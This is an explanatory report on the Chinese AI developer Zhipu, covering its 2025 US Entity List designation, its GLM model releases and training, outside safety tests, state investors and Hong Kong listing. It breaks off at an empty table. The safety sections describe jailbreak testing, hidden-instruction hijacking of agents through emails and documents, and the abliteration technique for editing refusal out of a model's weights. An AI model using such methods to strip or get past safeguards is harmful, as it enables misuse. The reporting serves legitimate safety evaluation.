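# Zhipu AI in 2025: US export restrictions, GLM models, stock listing and the promised safety framework

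## What is Zhipu, and why did the United States blacklist it in January 2025?

Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI coding assistants. Researchers from a Tsinghua University laboratory, including the computer scientist Tang Jie, founded it in 2019. Zhang Peng was its chief executive in 2025. Its Chinese legal name was Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and it took Z.ai as its international brand in 2025. The registered name on its Hong Kong share offering is Knowledge Atlas Technology, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

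Zhipu's main product is a family of models called GLM. In 2022 it released GLM-130B, a large Chinese and English model that anyone could download, followed by the conversational model ChatGLM in 2023 and GLM-4 in 2024. Businesses pay to use the models through an online platform, bigmodel.cn, or to have Zhipu install them on their own machines. Zhipu also has a consumer chatbot, Zhipu Qingyan, which it says has tens of millions of users in China. The Wire China, a business magazine, called Zhipu the oldest and largest of China's AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, the voluntary safety pledges that AI developers made in May 2024.

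On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department announced it was adding Zhipu to its Entity List. Zhipu was the first Chinese company specialising in language models to be listed. The electronics group Huawei, which also builds such models, had been on the list since 2019.

### How the Entity List works

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send goods or technology covered by US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, has published it since 1997. At first it covered organisations that might divert goods to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. It now also covers organisations involved in any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

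A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so any single department can keep a company on the list. To add an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so, which is much less than proof. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explain that the organisation need not have broken an export rule or even handled an American product. BIS can also act without prior notice or public comment.

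Licence requirements vary by entry. Zhipu's entry is of the broadest kind and covers every item subject to the US Export Administration Regulations. Besides goods shipped from America, the regulations cover foreign products with more than a minimal share of controlled American content and some foreign products made directly with American technology or software. A supplier who wants to send Zhipu any of these items must apply for a licence from BIS, which reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The same requirement applies when Zhipu is only the purchaser or freight agent.

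The Federal Register (2025) entries for Zhipu and its subsidiaries have no "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the licence requirement to a wider class of foreign-made goods. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, an early newsletter post that translated the company's response, wrongly reported that Zhipu had received one.

The Entity List restricts what can be sent to Zhipu. It does not stop Americans from buying from the company, and BIS has no authority over imports. Downloading a GLM model or paying to use one is therefore not an Entity List violation in itself, though an American customer who sent Zhipu controlled technical data in the process could still break the rules. BIS treats any transaction with a listed company as a "red flag" that calls for extra checks, and many corporate lawyers will presumably advise clients to avoid Zhipu altogether.

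The Entity List does not itself forbid Americans to buy shares in the companies on it. But separate US rules on investment in Chinese technology took effect in the same month. Zhipu's lawyers advised that, under those rules, its place on the Entity List barred Americans from acquiring a stake before its shares traded publicly, though they could buy shares once trading began. Zhipu therefore excluded American investors from its Hong Kong offering, and said so in its prospectus.

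### The January 2025 rule and its evidence

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025 and added eleven Chinese entities. One, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, works on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. BIS listed the other ten for advancing China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". These are:

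- Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, the parent company, with "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as aliases
- Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology
- Beijing Yuanyin Intelligent Technology
- Beijing Zhipu Future Technology
- Beijing Zhipu Linghang Technology
- Beijing Zhipu Qingyan Technology
- Hangzhou Zhipu Huazhang Technology
- Nanjing Zhihu Information Technology
- Shanghai Zhipu Huanyu Technology
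- Shenzhen Zhipu Future Technology

All ten appear to be Zhipu entities, although a Reuters report in the Malay Mail described only most of them that way. Zhipu's prospectus says that the US government listed the company "and nine of our subsidiaries", which makes ten. Lingxin and Yuanyin are less obviously linked to Zhipu by name, but both have offices in the Beijing building that houses the parent company.

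The quoted phrase is more or less the whole public case against Zhipu. The Federal Register notice names no military customer, contract, research project or model. It gives no dates and does not distinguish between the parent company and subsidiaries such as the one in Hangzhou. BIS was more specific about the lithography firm, describing the technology and its use. It devoted far more space in the same document to explaining why it was removing three Indian nuclear organisations from the list. The accompanying press release, BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), adds a remark from Under Secretary Alan Estevez about "consequences for supporting the PRC's military modernization" but no further facts about Zhipu.

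The committee may have had evidence it did not publish. The legal standard requires specific facts, but the notice does not have to set them out, and some may well be classified. From the notice's wording, an outsider cannot tell whether the government was accusing Zhipu of working with the Chinese military or its suppliers, or of doing advanced AI research in China, some of which the military can be expected to use. The second accusation would fit almost any capable Chinese developer, particularly one that gives its models away, which would leave open why Zhipu was the first of the specialist start-ups to be listed.

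Timing may partly explain the listing, which the same Reuters report described as one of many export restrictions from the administration's final weeks. On the same day, the Commerce Department listed companies linked to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. A chip Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC matched one found inside a Huawei AI processor. The department also tightened its rules for chip factories, and two days earlier it had published a plan to control the spread of advanced AI worldwide. Zhipu was one target of a broad set of restrictions, so it is harder to draw conclusions from its selection.

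### Zhipu's reply

Zhipu responded the same night with a statement dated 15 January. The company strongly opposed the decision, saying it "lacks factual basis", and said the listing would "not materially affect our business" because Zhipu had the core technology of large models from end to end.

The first claim is hard to assess, since BIS published no facts to rebut. Zhipu's statement describes the company's university origins, its models and its commitment to high safety standards, but never mentions the military. It does not say that Zhipu has no military customers or that it refuses such work.

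Zhipu's second claim was that it designs its own models and does not depend on American ones. That seems fair, but export controls mostly restrict hardware and the software used with it, and a company that owns all of its model code can still need another company's chips to train the model.

Outside observers disagreed about what the listing would do. The regulatory news service MLex expected it to hurt business confidence and cooperation abroad, and saw it as a downside of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025). A Chinese blogger quoted by Geopolitechs took the listing almost as a compliment, a sign that Washington feared Chinese competition, and argued that Zhipu could survive it as Huawei had.

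### Did the listing affect the business?

Zhipu's prediction held up well for sales. Revenue in the first half of 2025, its first six months on the blacklist, was more than four times that of a year earlier, and a tenth of it came from abroad. Research spending rose by 86% over the same period. Zhipu could still get computing power from outside providers, and it attributed its growing costs partly to buying much more of it.

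Zhipu's December 2025 prospectus, however, differs in tone from the January statement. The company told investors that its blacklisting "restricts our ability to purchase or otherwise access" goods, software and technology covered by US export rules. It said it had set up compliance measures but could not promise that staff would follow them strictly or that the measures would be enough. It warned that Washington might impose further sanctions, and that export controls could affect the prices and services of its computing suppliers. It also said that the absence of American investors could lower its share price and make the shares harder to trade.

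Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have every reason to list any misfortune they can think of. These passages are therefore weak evidence that the blacklisting had done serious damage by then. They do show that Zhipu no longer presented the blacklisting as immaterial once it was liable for what it told investors. The exclusion of Americans from the offering hurt Zhipu but did not cripple it. Caixin reported that the offer price valued the company at HK$51.8 billion, about $6.7 billion.

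The listing's effect on chips is harder to isolate, because Zhipu could not freely buy Nvidia's best products even before January 2025. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China since October 2022. The listing added a barrier to the less powerful chips that other Chinese companies could still import, and to all other American software and equipment. It may have contributed to any later move towards Chinese hardware, but the general controls and Beijing's wish for domestic suppliers probably mattered at least as much.

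Zhipu has clearly moved toward Chinese chips. By mid-2025 it said its models were compatible with more than 40 chip platforms. In August 2026 TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that the company was adding more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips, as registered users of its developer platform rose by about two million in little over a month. Two weeks later Zhipu launched GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had already offered to developers anonymously as Ox Alpha. According to Yicai's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), the company said that Chinese-made chips had handled every request in that trial. An article on a Chinese state news site, *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), put the number of chips at 100,000 and the volume at more than 60 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

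These claims are about running a model, which is easier than training one. Each user's request is a fairly small job, so an operator can spread millions of them over many slower chips. In training, thousands of chips have to work on the same calculation for weeks, exchanging results constantly, and a slow connection or a faulty chip can hold up all the rest. Training also depends on software that Nvidia has refined for well over a decade. A company might therefore serve all its customers on Chinese chips and still train its models on American ones.

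Zhipu's most direct claim about training hardware concerns a smaller model, the image generator GLM-Image. Zhipu released it in January 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend processors. That is a real step, but an image generator needs far less computing than a flagship language model. The August 2026 announcements about GLM-5.3-Flash describe the chips that run the model and don't establish which chips trained it.

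Chips described as Chinese can also contain parts made elsewhere. The Huawei processor in the Sophgo affair was an Ascend 910B, and the part that drew investigators' attention was made by TSMC in Taiwan. A company that relies on Huawei may therefore still be exposed to export controls through Huawei's suppliers.

Zhipu appears to have still been on the Entity List in early December 2026. A removal takes effect only when BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, and BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), which collects the agency's announcements from July 2025 to November 2026, lists none for Zhipu. BIS did loosen its policy on chips for China in January 2026, when it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, case by case for approved Chinese customers. But it announced no exemption for companies on the Entity List, and Zhipu's entry still carries the presumption of denial.

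A later US rule that does not name Zhipu may affect the company more than its blacklisting. The Entity List controls shipments, so it does not cover renting time on chips in a foreign data centre. Zhipu warned in its prospectus that the United States might close this gap, which it did on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing to any company headquartered in China, whether or not it is on the Entity List. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Malaysia and Singapore, the source of nearly all Zhipu's foreign revenue in the first half of 2025.

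## Which models did Zhipu release, and how were they tested?

Zhipu kept up a quick pace of releases after the US blacklisting. In 2025 it put four generations of language models online as open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model on their own machines. The main releases were:

- 14 April: GLM-4-0414, a general-purpose family with 9 or 32 billion parameters, and GLM-Z1, a version trained to reason at length about mathematics, code and logic
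- 28 July: GLM-4.5 and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air, for reasoning, coding and "agentic" work, in which a model completes a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser
- 30 September: GLM-4.6, an upgrade for coding and agents that could take in about 200,000 tokens at once, up from 128,000
- 22 December: GLM-4.7, another upgrade aimed mainly at programmers, 17 days before Zhipu's shares began trading

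Zhipu released all of these under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice.

### How GLM-4.5 works

GLM-4.5 was Zhipu's first mixture-of-experts model. Such a model splits most of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. It therefore uses only some of its parameters to process each token, while an ordinary language model uses all of them. In GLM-4.5, the router picks eight of the 160 experts in each such layer, and one more expert always runs, according to the GLM-4.5 Team's *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report by Zhipu and Tsinghua researchers.

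GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters but uses 32 billion, about 9%, for any one token. It therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests, though all 355 billion must still be held in memory. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion. Two Chinese rivals were larger: DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion and Kimi K2 about a trillion. Zhipu's researchers gave GLM-4.5 more and narrower layers than those models because they had found that deeper models reasoned better.

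Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens. Most of the documents were English and Chinese web pages, and the rest included books, papers, social media posts and code. The team sorted the web pages by quality, threw out the worst and showed the model the best ones more than three times. Later stages of training concentrated on whole code repositories, worked solutions that another model had written, and records of simulated agents doing tasks.

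Post-training then turned this raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The team first built three "expert models", for reasoning, agentic tasks and general chat. (These are unrelated to the small experts inside each layer.) The team trained each model on a small set of worked examples, then improved it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful behaviour more likely.

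For agentic tasks, the model made several attempts at each problem, and the team credited each attempt with its reward minus the group's average reward. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same thing happens in mathematics training, so the researchers moved to harder questions as the model improved. In an experiment on a smaller model, they switched to questions it had failed eight times out of eight but could solve at least once in 512 tries. Its scores kept rising, while those of a version that stayed on moderately hard questions levelled off.

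The team then collected millions of answers from the three models and trained a single model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Because some answers included long reasoning and others did not, users can switch GLM-4.5 between a thinking mode and a direct mode. A last round of reinforcement learning used human preferences, ratings from other AI models and fixed rules to improve how the model followed instructions and to remove rare faults, such as mixing languages.

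### GLM-4.5's scores

In August 2025, Zhipu reported that GLM-4.5 scored 70.1% on TAU-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It scored 91.0% on AIME 24, a set of American competition mathematics problems, and 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Its average score across 12 benchmarks was the third highest among the models Zhipu compared.

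Zhipu chose those 12 benchmarks and ran the tests itself. It published its evaluation code so others could check the results, but it made choices that affect the scores, such as using its own "optimized" simulated customer for TAU-Bench. Performance also varied by type of task, which the overall ranking doesn't show. On the two coding benchmarks, GLM-4.5 averaged 50.9%, behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 53.0% and Claude Opus 4 at 55.5%. Human experts also compared the models on 52 programming tasks that Zhipu had written, and GLM-4.5 lost to Sonnet 4 on half and won on 40%. It's somewhat reassuring that Zhipu published that result.

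These scores are now well out of date. By July 2026, the best model in a US government comparison scored 89.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%. All five models in that comparison scored at least 97% on a mock version of the 2025 AIME.

### The 2026 models and the distance to the frontier

GLM-5 followed in February 2026 and was about twice the size of GLM-4.5. Zhipu's release page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 28.5 trillion training tokens. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, could take in a million tokens at once. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that it was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

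The US government comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was less flattering. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a testing body within the Commerce Department, which also blacklisted Zhipu. Its staff downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers. They reproduced Zhipu's scores on two public benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics, so Zhipu appears to have reported those scores honestly.

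Zhipu's broader claim, that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, held up less well. On an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. GLM-5.2 was also well behind the older Opus 4.6. Because no developer can have trained on the answers, the test is a better guide than public benchmarks, though it covers only one kind of programming. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

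The next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. It scored 60 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That put it on a par with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zhipu released its newest model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November 2026. The model passes each token through the same group of layers several times, which lets it reason more deeply without adding parameters. According to Luo's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026), Zhipu says the model matches the intelligence of models with two to three trillion parameters. Zhipu said it would open the model to outside developers after a safety evaluation and later release the weights. Developers got access on 2 December, at the same price as the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*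 (2026). Neither report describes what the evaluation covered.

Comparing GLM-5.4 with a size class does not show how far it is from any one rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since August, so GLM-5.4 is probably some months behind them. Zhipu may soon narrow the gap. Lü (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that management expected to launch GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December.

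### What Zhipu has published about safety

The GLM-4.5 report covers training and performance at length, but it evaluates safety with only one benchmark, SafetyBench. The benchmark has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese on seven subjects, including mental health, illegal activities, privacy and bias. GLM-4.5 answered 89.9% correctly, close to Kimi K2 at 90.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 89.7%. It scored lowest on unfairness and bias, at 77.4%, and the GLM-4.5 Team acknowledged this as an area for improvement.

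A multiple-choice test shows whether a model can recognise the safe answer, but not what it does when someone asks for help with something dangerous. A model could correctly mark poisoning a neighbour as illegal and still explain how to do it. SafetyBench also has no category for biological weapons or for breaking into computers, and the report contains no other test of those abilities. During training, human raters considered safety as one of several qualities when they compared answers, but Zhipu did not report how much difference this made.

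The release page for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 covers performance but has no safety results. CAISI noted that Zhipu had reported no GLM-5.2 results for cyber benchmarks, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

That changed in part with the model card *GLM-5.3*, which includes three tests of hacking ability. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known security flaws. ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure how well it turns flaws into working attacks.

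| Zhipu's reported results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours, of 869) | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but solved only about half as many attack tasks. The results look broadly trustworthy, since CAISI also ran ExploitBench on two of the models and got only slightly lower scores (21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8).

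Zhipu called this cyber capability "emergent" and said it had developed faster than expected. The word is a little misleading, because Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The card presents the results mainly as achievements and contains no tests of biological knowledge or of how often the model refuses harmful requests.

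### What independent testers found

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is probably the most detailed outside test of a GLM model's safeguards. No comparable public test seems to exist for GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 or GLM-4.7.

To test for cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests. It gave them to each model plainly and then again with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. For each model, it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

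GLM-5.2 never refused, however, when CAISI tested it as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, in sessions of up to 300 turns. Each task required it to build an attack on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Its refusals thus seem to depend heavily on how a request sounds, so an attacker can simply leave out the malicious purpose. This is a hard problem for any developer, because security professionals write exploits too.

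GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results are evidence that the model's refusals are weak, but not that its answers would help someone make a weapon.

The model did better against hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. CAISI planted attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked, but software that searched for new attacks eventually found some that did. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

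The comparison with American models was uneven because CAISI tested those with their developers' additional filters switched on, as the public gets them, but tested GLM-5.2 as a download without added filters. Zhipu's hosted service might have blocked more. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters, so this was the right version of an open-weight model to test.

Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested GLM-5.2 on security work and found it on a par with leading American models, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Zhipu might have illicitly distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by training it on their answers. The suggestion is unproven, and Zhipu did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

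### Why safeguards do not follow a download

When people use a model through its developer's website or API, the developer can screen their requests, watch for suspicious patterns, and close accounts. If the developer finds a serious flaw, it can withdraw the model that day and restore an older one. It can do none of this for a downloaded copy, which runs on someone else's servers and gets later corrections only if the user chooses to install them.

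The download includes the model's trained tendency to refuse, but users can remove that too. They can retrain the model on examples of compliance. They can also use abliteration, which involves comparing the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it complies, finding the pattern linked to refusal, and editing the weights to suppress it. CAISI did neither, so its results show only how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse through prompting, and a determined attacker could do more.

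Running even a compressed GLM-4.5 takes about eight Nvidia H100 chips, and later flagship models need more. That rules out most hobbyists, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of further safety evaluation, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying the release of a model's weights on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

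The delay gave defenders some time to find and fix flaws, and it gave Zhipu a last chance to change the weights before they went online on 28 August. After that, Zhipu could do little, and it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and that restriction does not expire, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* pointed out. GLM-5.3's licence is stricter than the earlier MIT licence, but only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue, which are not the likeliest attackers. They must pass a security review before offering the model as a service.

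There is still a good case for open release. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to another company, and no supplier can cut off its access. Outsiders can also examine the model without asking permission, as CAISI did. Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

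Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the ExploitGym tasks in six hours, while Kimi K3, the open-weight model that tied with it on the Artificial Analysis index, solved 70. This gap makes a common defense of open release weaker than usual for GLM-5.3. Defenders often argue that withholding one model achieves little because attackers can download another.

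## How close was Zhipu to the Chinese state, and who paid for its growth?

Zhipu gives away most of its models and spends far more than it earns, so investors have paid for most of its growth. Chinese government funds supplied nearly half the money it raised before its stock market listing. The rest came largely from private investors, including the technology companies Meituan, Ant Group and Tencent.

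### OpenAI's claims

On 25 June 2025, *Chinese Progress at the Front*, a post in OpenAI's policy newsletter, drew international attention to Zhipu's ties to the state. OpenAI presented Zhipu as part of the Chinese Communist Party's effort to get other governments to adopt Chinese AI. It wrote that the goal was to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before American or European rivals could.

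OpenAI gave very little support for its main claims:

| Claim | Support in the post | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1.4 billion of state-backed investment | None | Zhipu reported raising less than that from all investors combined |
| Numerous Chinese government contracts | None | Zhipu confirms that it has public-sector customers, but not how many |
| Active role in setting national AI standards | None | Plausible but unconfirmed |
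| Frequent contact with officials, including Premier Li Qiang | None | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Offers of national AI systems and Huawei-based hardware to governments and state firms in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Kenya | A mention of initiatives that its analysts had listed | Zhipu had some sales in Malaysia and Singapore |
| A content-safety laboratory in Dubai | Unnamed Chinese sources | Unconfirmed |
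| Investment from Prosperity7, a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, in a $400 million round | None | Zhipu confirms the investment but reported a smaller round |

Contact with officials and work on standards would be normal for a leading AI company in China or most other countries. Without dates or the names of any standards, these two claims are weak evidence of how much influence the government has over Zhipu.

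Some press reports overstated OpenAI's claims about Zhipu's overseas business. OpenAI wrote that Zhipu was "offering" systems to foreign governments, and mentioned procurement contracts only as evidence of Zhipu's links with the Chinese government. Reuters' *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground* (2025) reported that Zhipu had made progress in "securing government contracts across several regions", and Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* reported much the same.

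OpenAI was also selling a rival product. A month earlier it had launched OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments develop their own AI capability in coordination with the US government, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*. Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) reported OpenAI's claim that Zhipu was pitching itself to governments as an alternative to this programme. OpenAI mentioned the programme in its post, so it did not hide the conflict of interest. But because it was competing for the same customers, it had a reason to portray Zhipu as an arm of a foreign government, and its unsourced figures deserve little weight on their own.

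The Standard reported that Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Its chairman, Liu Debing, had said a week before the post that Zhipu hoped to "contribute China's AI power to the world".

### The $1.4 billion and the state investors

Zhipu reported in its prospectus that it had raised 8.36 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion, in eight rounds. The last round closed in May 2025, a month before OpenAI's post. Even if all of that money had come from government funds, the total would have been roughly $200 million less than OpenAI's figure of $1.4 billion. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the gap remains unexplained.

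Two Shanghai state investors announced on 2 July 2025 that they were putting 1 billion yuan into Zhipu, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*. This investment does not close the gap, because it was announced a week after OpenAI published its number, and the prospectus records only 500 million yuan from the Shanghai fund that these investors' district government finances.

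The state's actual contribution was still large. Nine funds that government bodies control or mainly finance put in about 4 billion yuan, or some $560 million, judging by the investments and shareholdings in the prospectus:

| Main government backer | Invested (million yuan) | Stake before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | 3.90% |
| Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | 2.05% |
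| Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | 2.05% |
| Zhuhai city | 500 | 2.05% |
| Beijing city | 400 | 1.98% |
| Hangzhou city | 350 | 1.44% |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | 1.23% |
| Chengdu High-tech Zone | 300 | 1.23% |
| National social security fund | 229 | 1.66% |
| Total | 4,029 | 17.59% |

This count is conservative because it leaves out several funds with some state money or a state-controlled manager, as well as Prosperity7, whose state links are Saudi. Prosperity7 invested 213 million yuan (about $30 million) in a round that Zhipu recorded at 1.36 billion yuan (about $190 million), less than half the figure OpenAI gave for the round.

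Most of the Chinese state money came late. The nine funds supplied more than four-fifths of Zhipu's final private round, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and raised 4.38 billion yuan. Investors in that round paid 60.52 yuan a share, compared with 3.87 yuan in the first round, after adjusting for a later share split. This is why the government funds provided 48% of the money but held less than 18% of the company.

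Eight of the nine funds belong to local governments, and Zhipu has subsidiaries in all the cities involved. Chinese local governments often invest in companies to bring jobs and tax revenue to their area, which may explain much of this investment better than any plan from Beijing. The Tianjin investment looks like an example. Zhipu set up a Tianjin subsidiary in October 2024 with registered capital of 950 million yuan, and the Tianjin fund invested the same amount in December.

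Zhipu's founders and the entities that hold shares for its staff had agreed to vote together. They held 33% of the company before the listing and about 30% afterwards, while no fund in the table held more than 4%. Zhipu was therefore a founder-controlled company with a lot of state money, not a state-owned one. The government also had influence beyond its shareholdings. Zhipu's early investors, both state and private, approved its annual budget, and the Chinese government can put pressure on any AI company through regulation.

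### Government customers at home and abroad

Zhipu's customers include public-sector bodies. Its prospectus describes, for example, a model for city transport authorities that monitors bus flow and estimates arrival times. Zhipu had more than 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025, but its main revenue tables do not separate public bodies from private companies.

Zhipu's largest customer accounted for 11% of revenue in the first half of 2025, down from 19% in 2024, and its top five for 40%, down from 45.5%. About 85% of revenue came from models that Zhipu installed on customers' own machines. This arrangement suits both government agencies and many private companies, so it is weak evidence about who the customers were.

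The overseas figures are more useful for testing OpenAI's claims. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 17.9 million yuan (about $2.5 million) from installing models in Southeast Asia, a category that includes Malaysia and Singapore. It earned another 0.9 million yuan elsewhere outside China, including in the United States. The figures do not show how many of these customers were governments.

So Zhipu could have earned at most about $120,000 from such installations in the Gulf and Kenya together. It may still have been making offers there, since government deals take time and a supplier might give away early projects to win later ones. Newsio's *Blacklisted by the U.S. and backed by Beijing* (2025) reported that Zhipu had offices in the Middle East, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia, and joint innovation centres in Indonesia and Vietnam. But by mid-2025 Zhipu was far from locking governments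 into its systems. OpenAI partly conceded this, writing that the projects were not on the scale of Stargate, its own programme of large data centres.

### The Hong Kong listing

Zhipu began preparing to go public while it was still raising money privately. Chang and Li reported in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* that the company signed an agreement with the investment bank CICC on 31 March 2025 and filed its first papers with China's securities regulator in April. Under such an agreement, a bank coaches a company for a listing in mainland China. Zhipu was the first of six leading Chinese AI start-ups to pursue a listing.

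Zhipu then applied to list in Hong Kong, first filing on 30 June 2025, five days after OpenAI's post. It could not meet the exchange's ordinary financial tests, so it used special rules for technology companies that have yet to make a profit.

In December, Zhipu passed the exchange's hearing and published its prospectus, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Smart Spectrum Announced, "The World's First Big Model Stock" Is Here!*. In a filing of 19 December under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, it named five firms to coordinate the share sale, all Hong Kong arms of Chinese financial groups.

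Zhipu offered 37.4 million new shares, 8.5% of the company, at HK$116.20 each. The sale raised over HK$4.3 billion, about $560 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *Knowledge Atlas Technology global offering and HK listing* (2026). The price valued Zhipu at about HK$51.2 billion. Caixin's figure of HK$51.8 billion matches the valuation if the banks used their option to sell 15% more shares. They seem to have used it, because share-capital figures from etnet, a Hong Kong financial data service, match the larger number of shares.

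The general public had a fairly small part in the offering. Zhipu set aside more than two-thirds of the shares for cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before a sale opens and agree not to sell for a while.

Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026) reports that Zhipu's market value passed HK$52.8 billion on 8 January 2026, its first day of trading. Cyberport is a government-owned technology park in Hong Kong where Zhipu is a tenant. Liu Debing thanked Cyberport and the Hong Kong government for their support. The Beijing city government also claimed some of the credit, writing in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) that the listing put the city at the forefront of the global AI race. Officials were clearly pleased, as most governments are when a local company does well.

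### Spending, sales and losses

Zhipu's research spending grew much faster than its sales up to 2024:

| Million yuan | Revenue | Research spending | Research per yuan of revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
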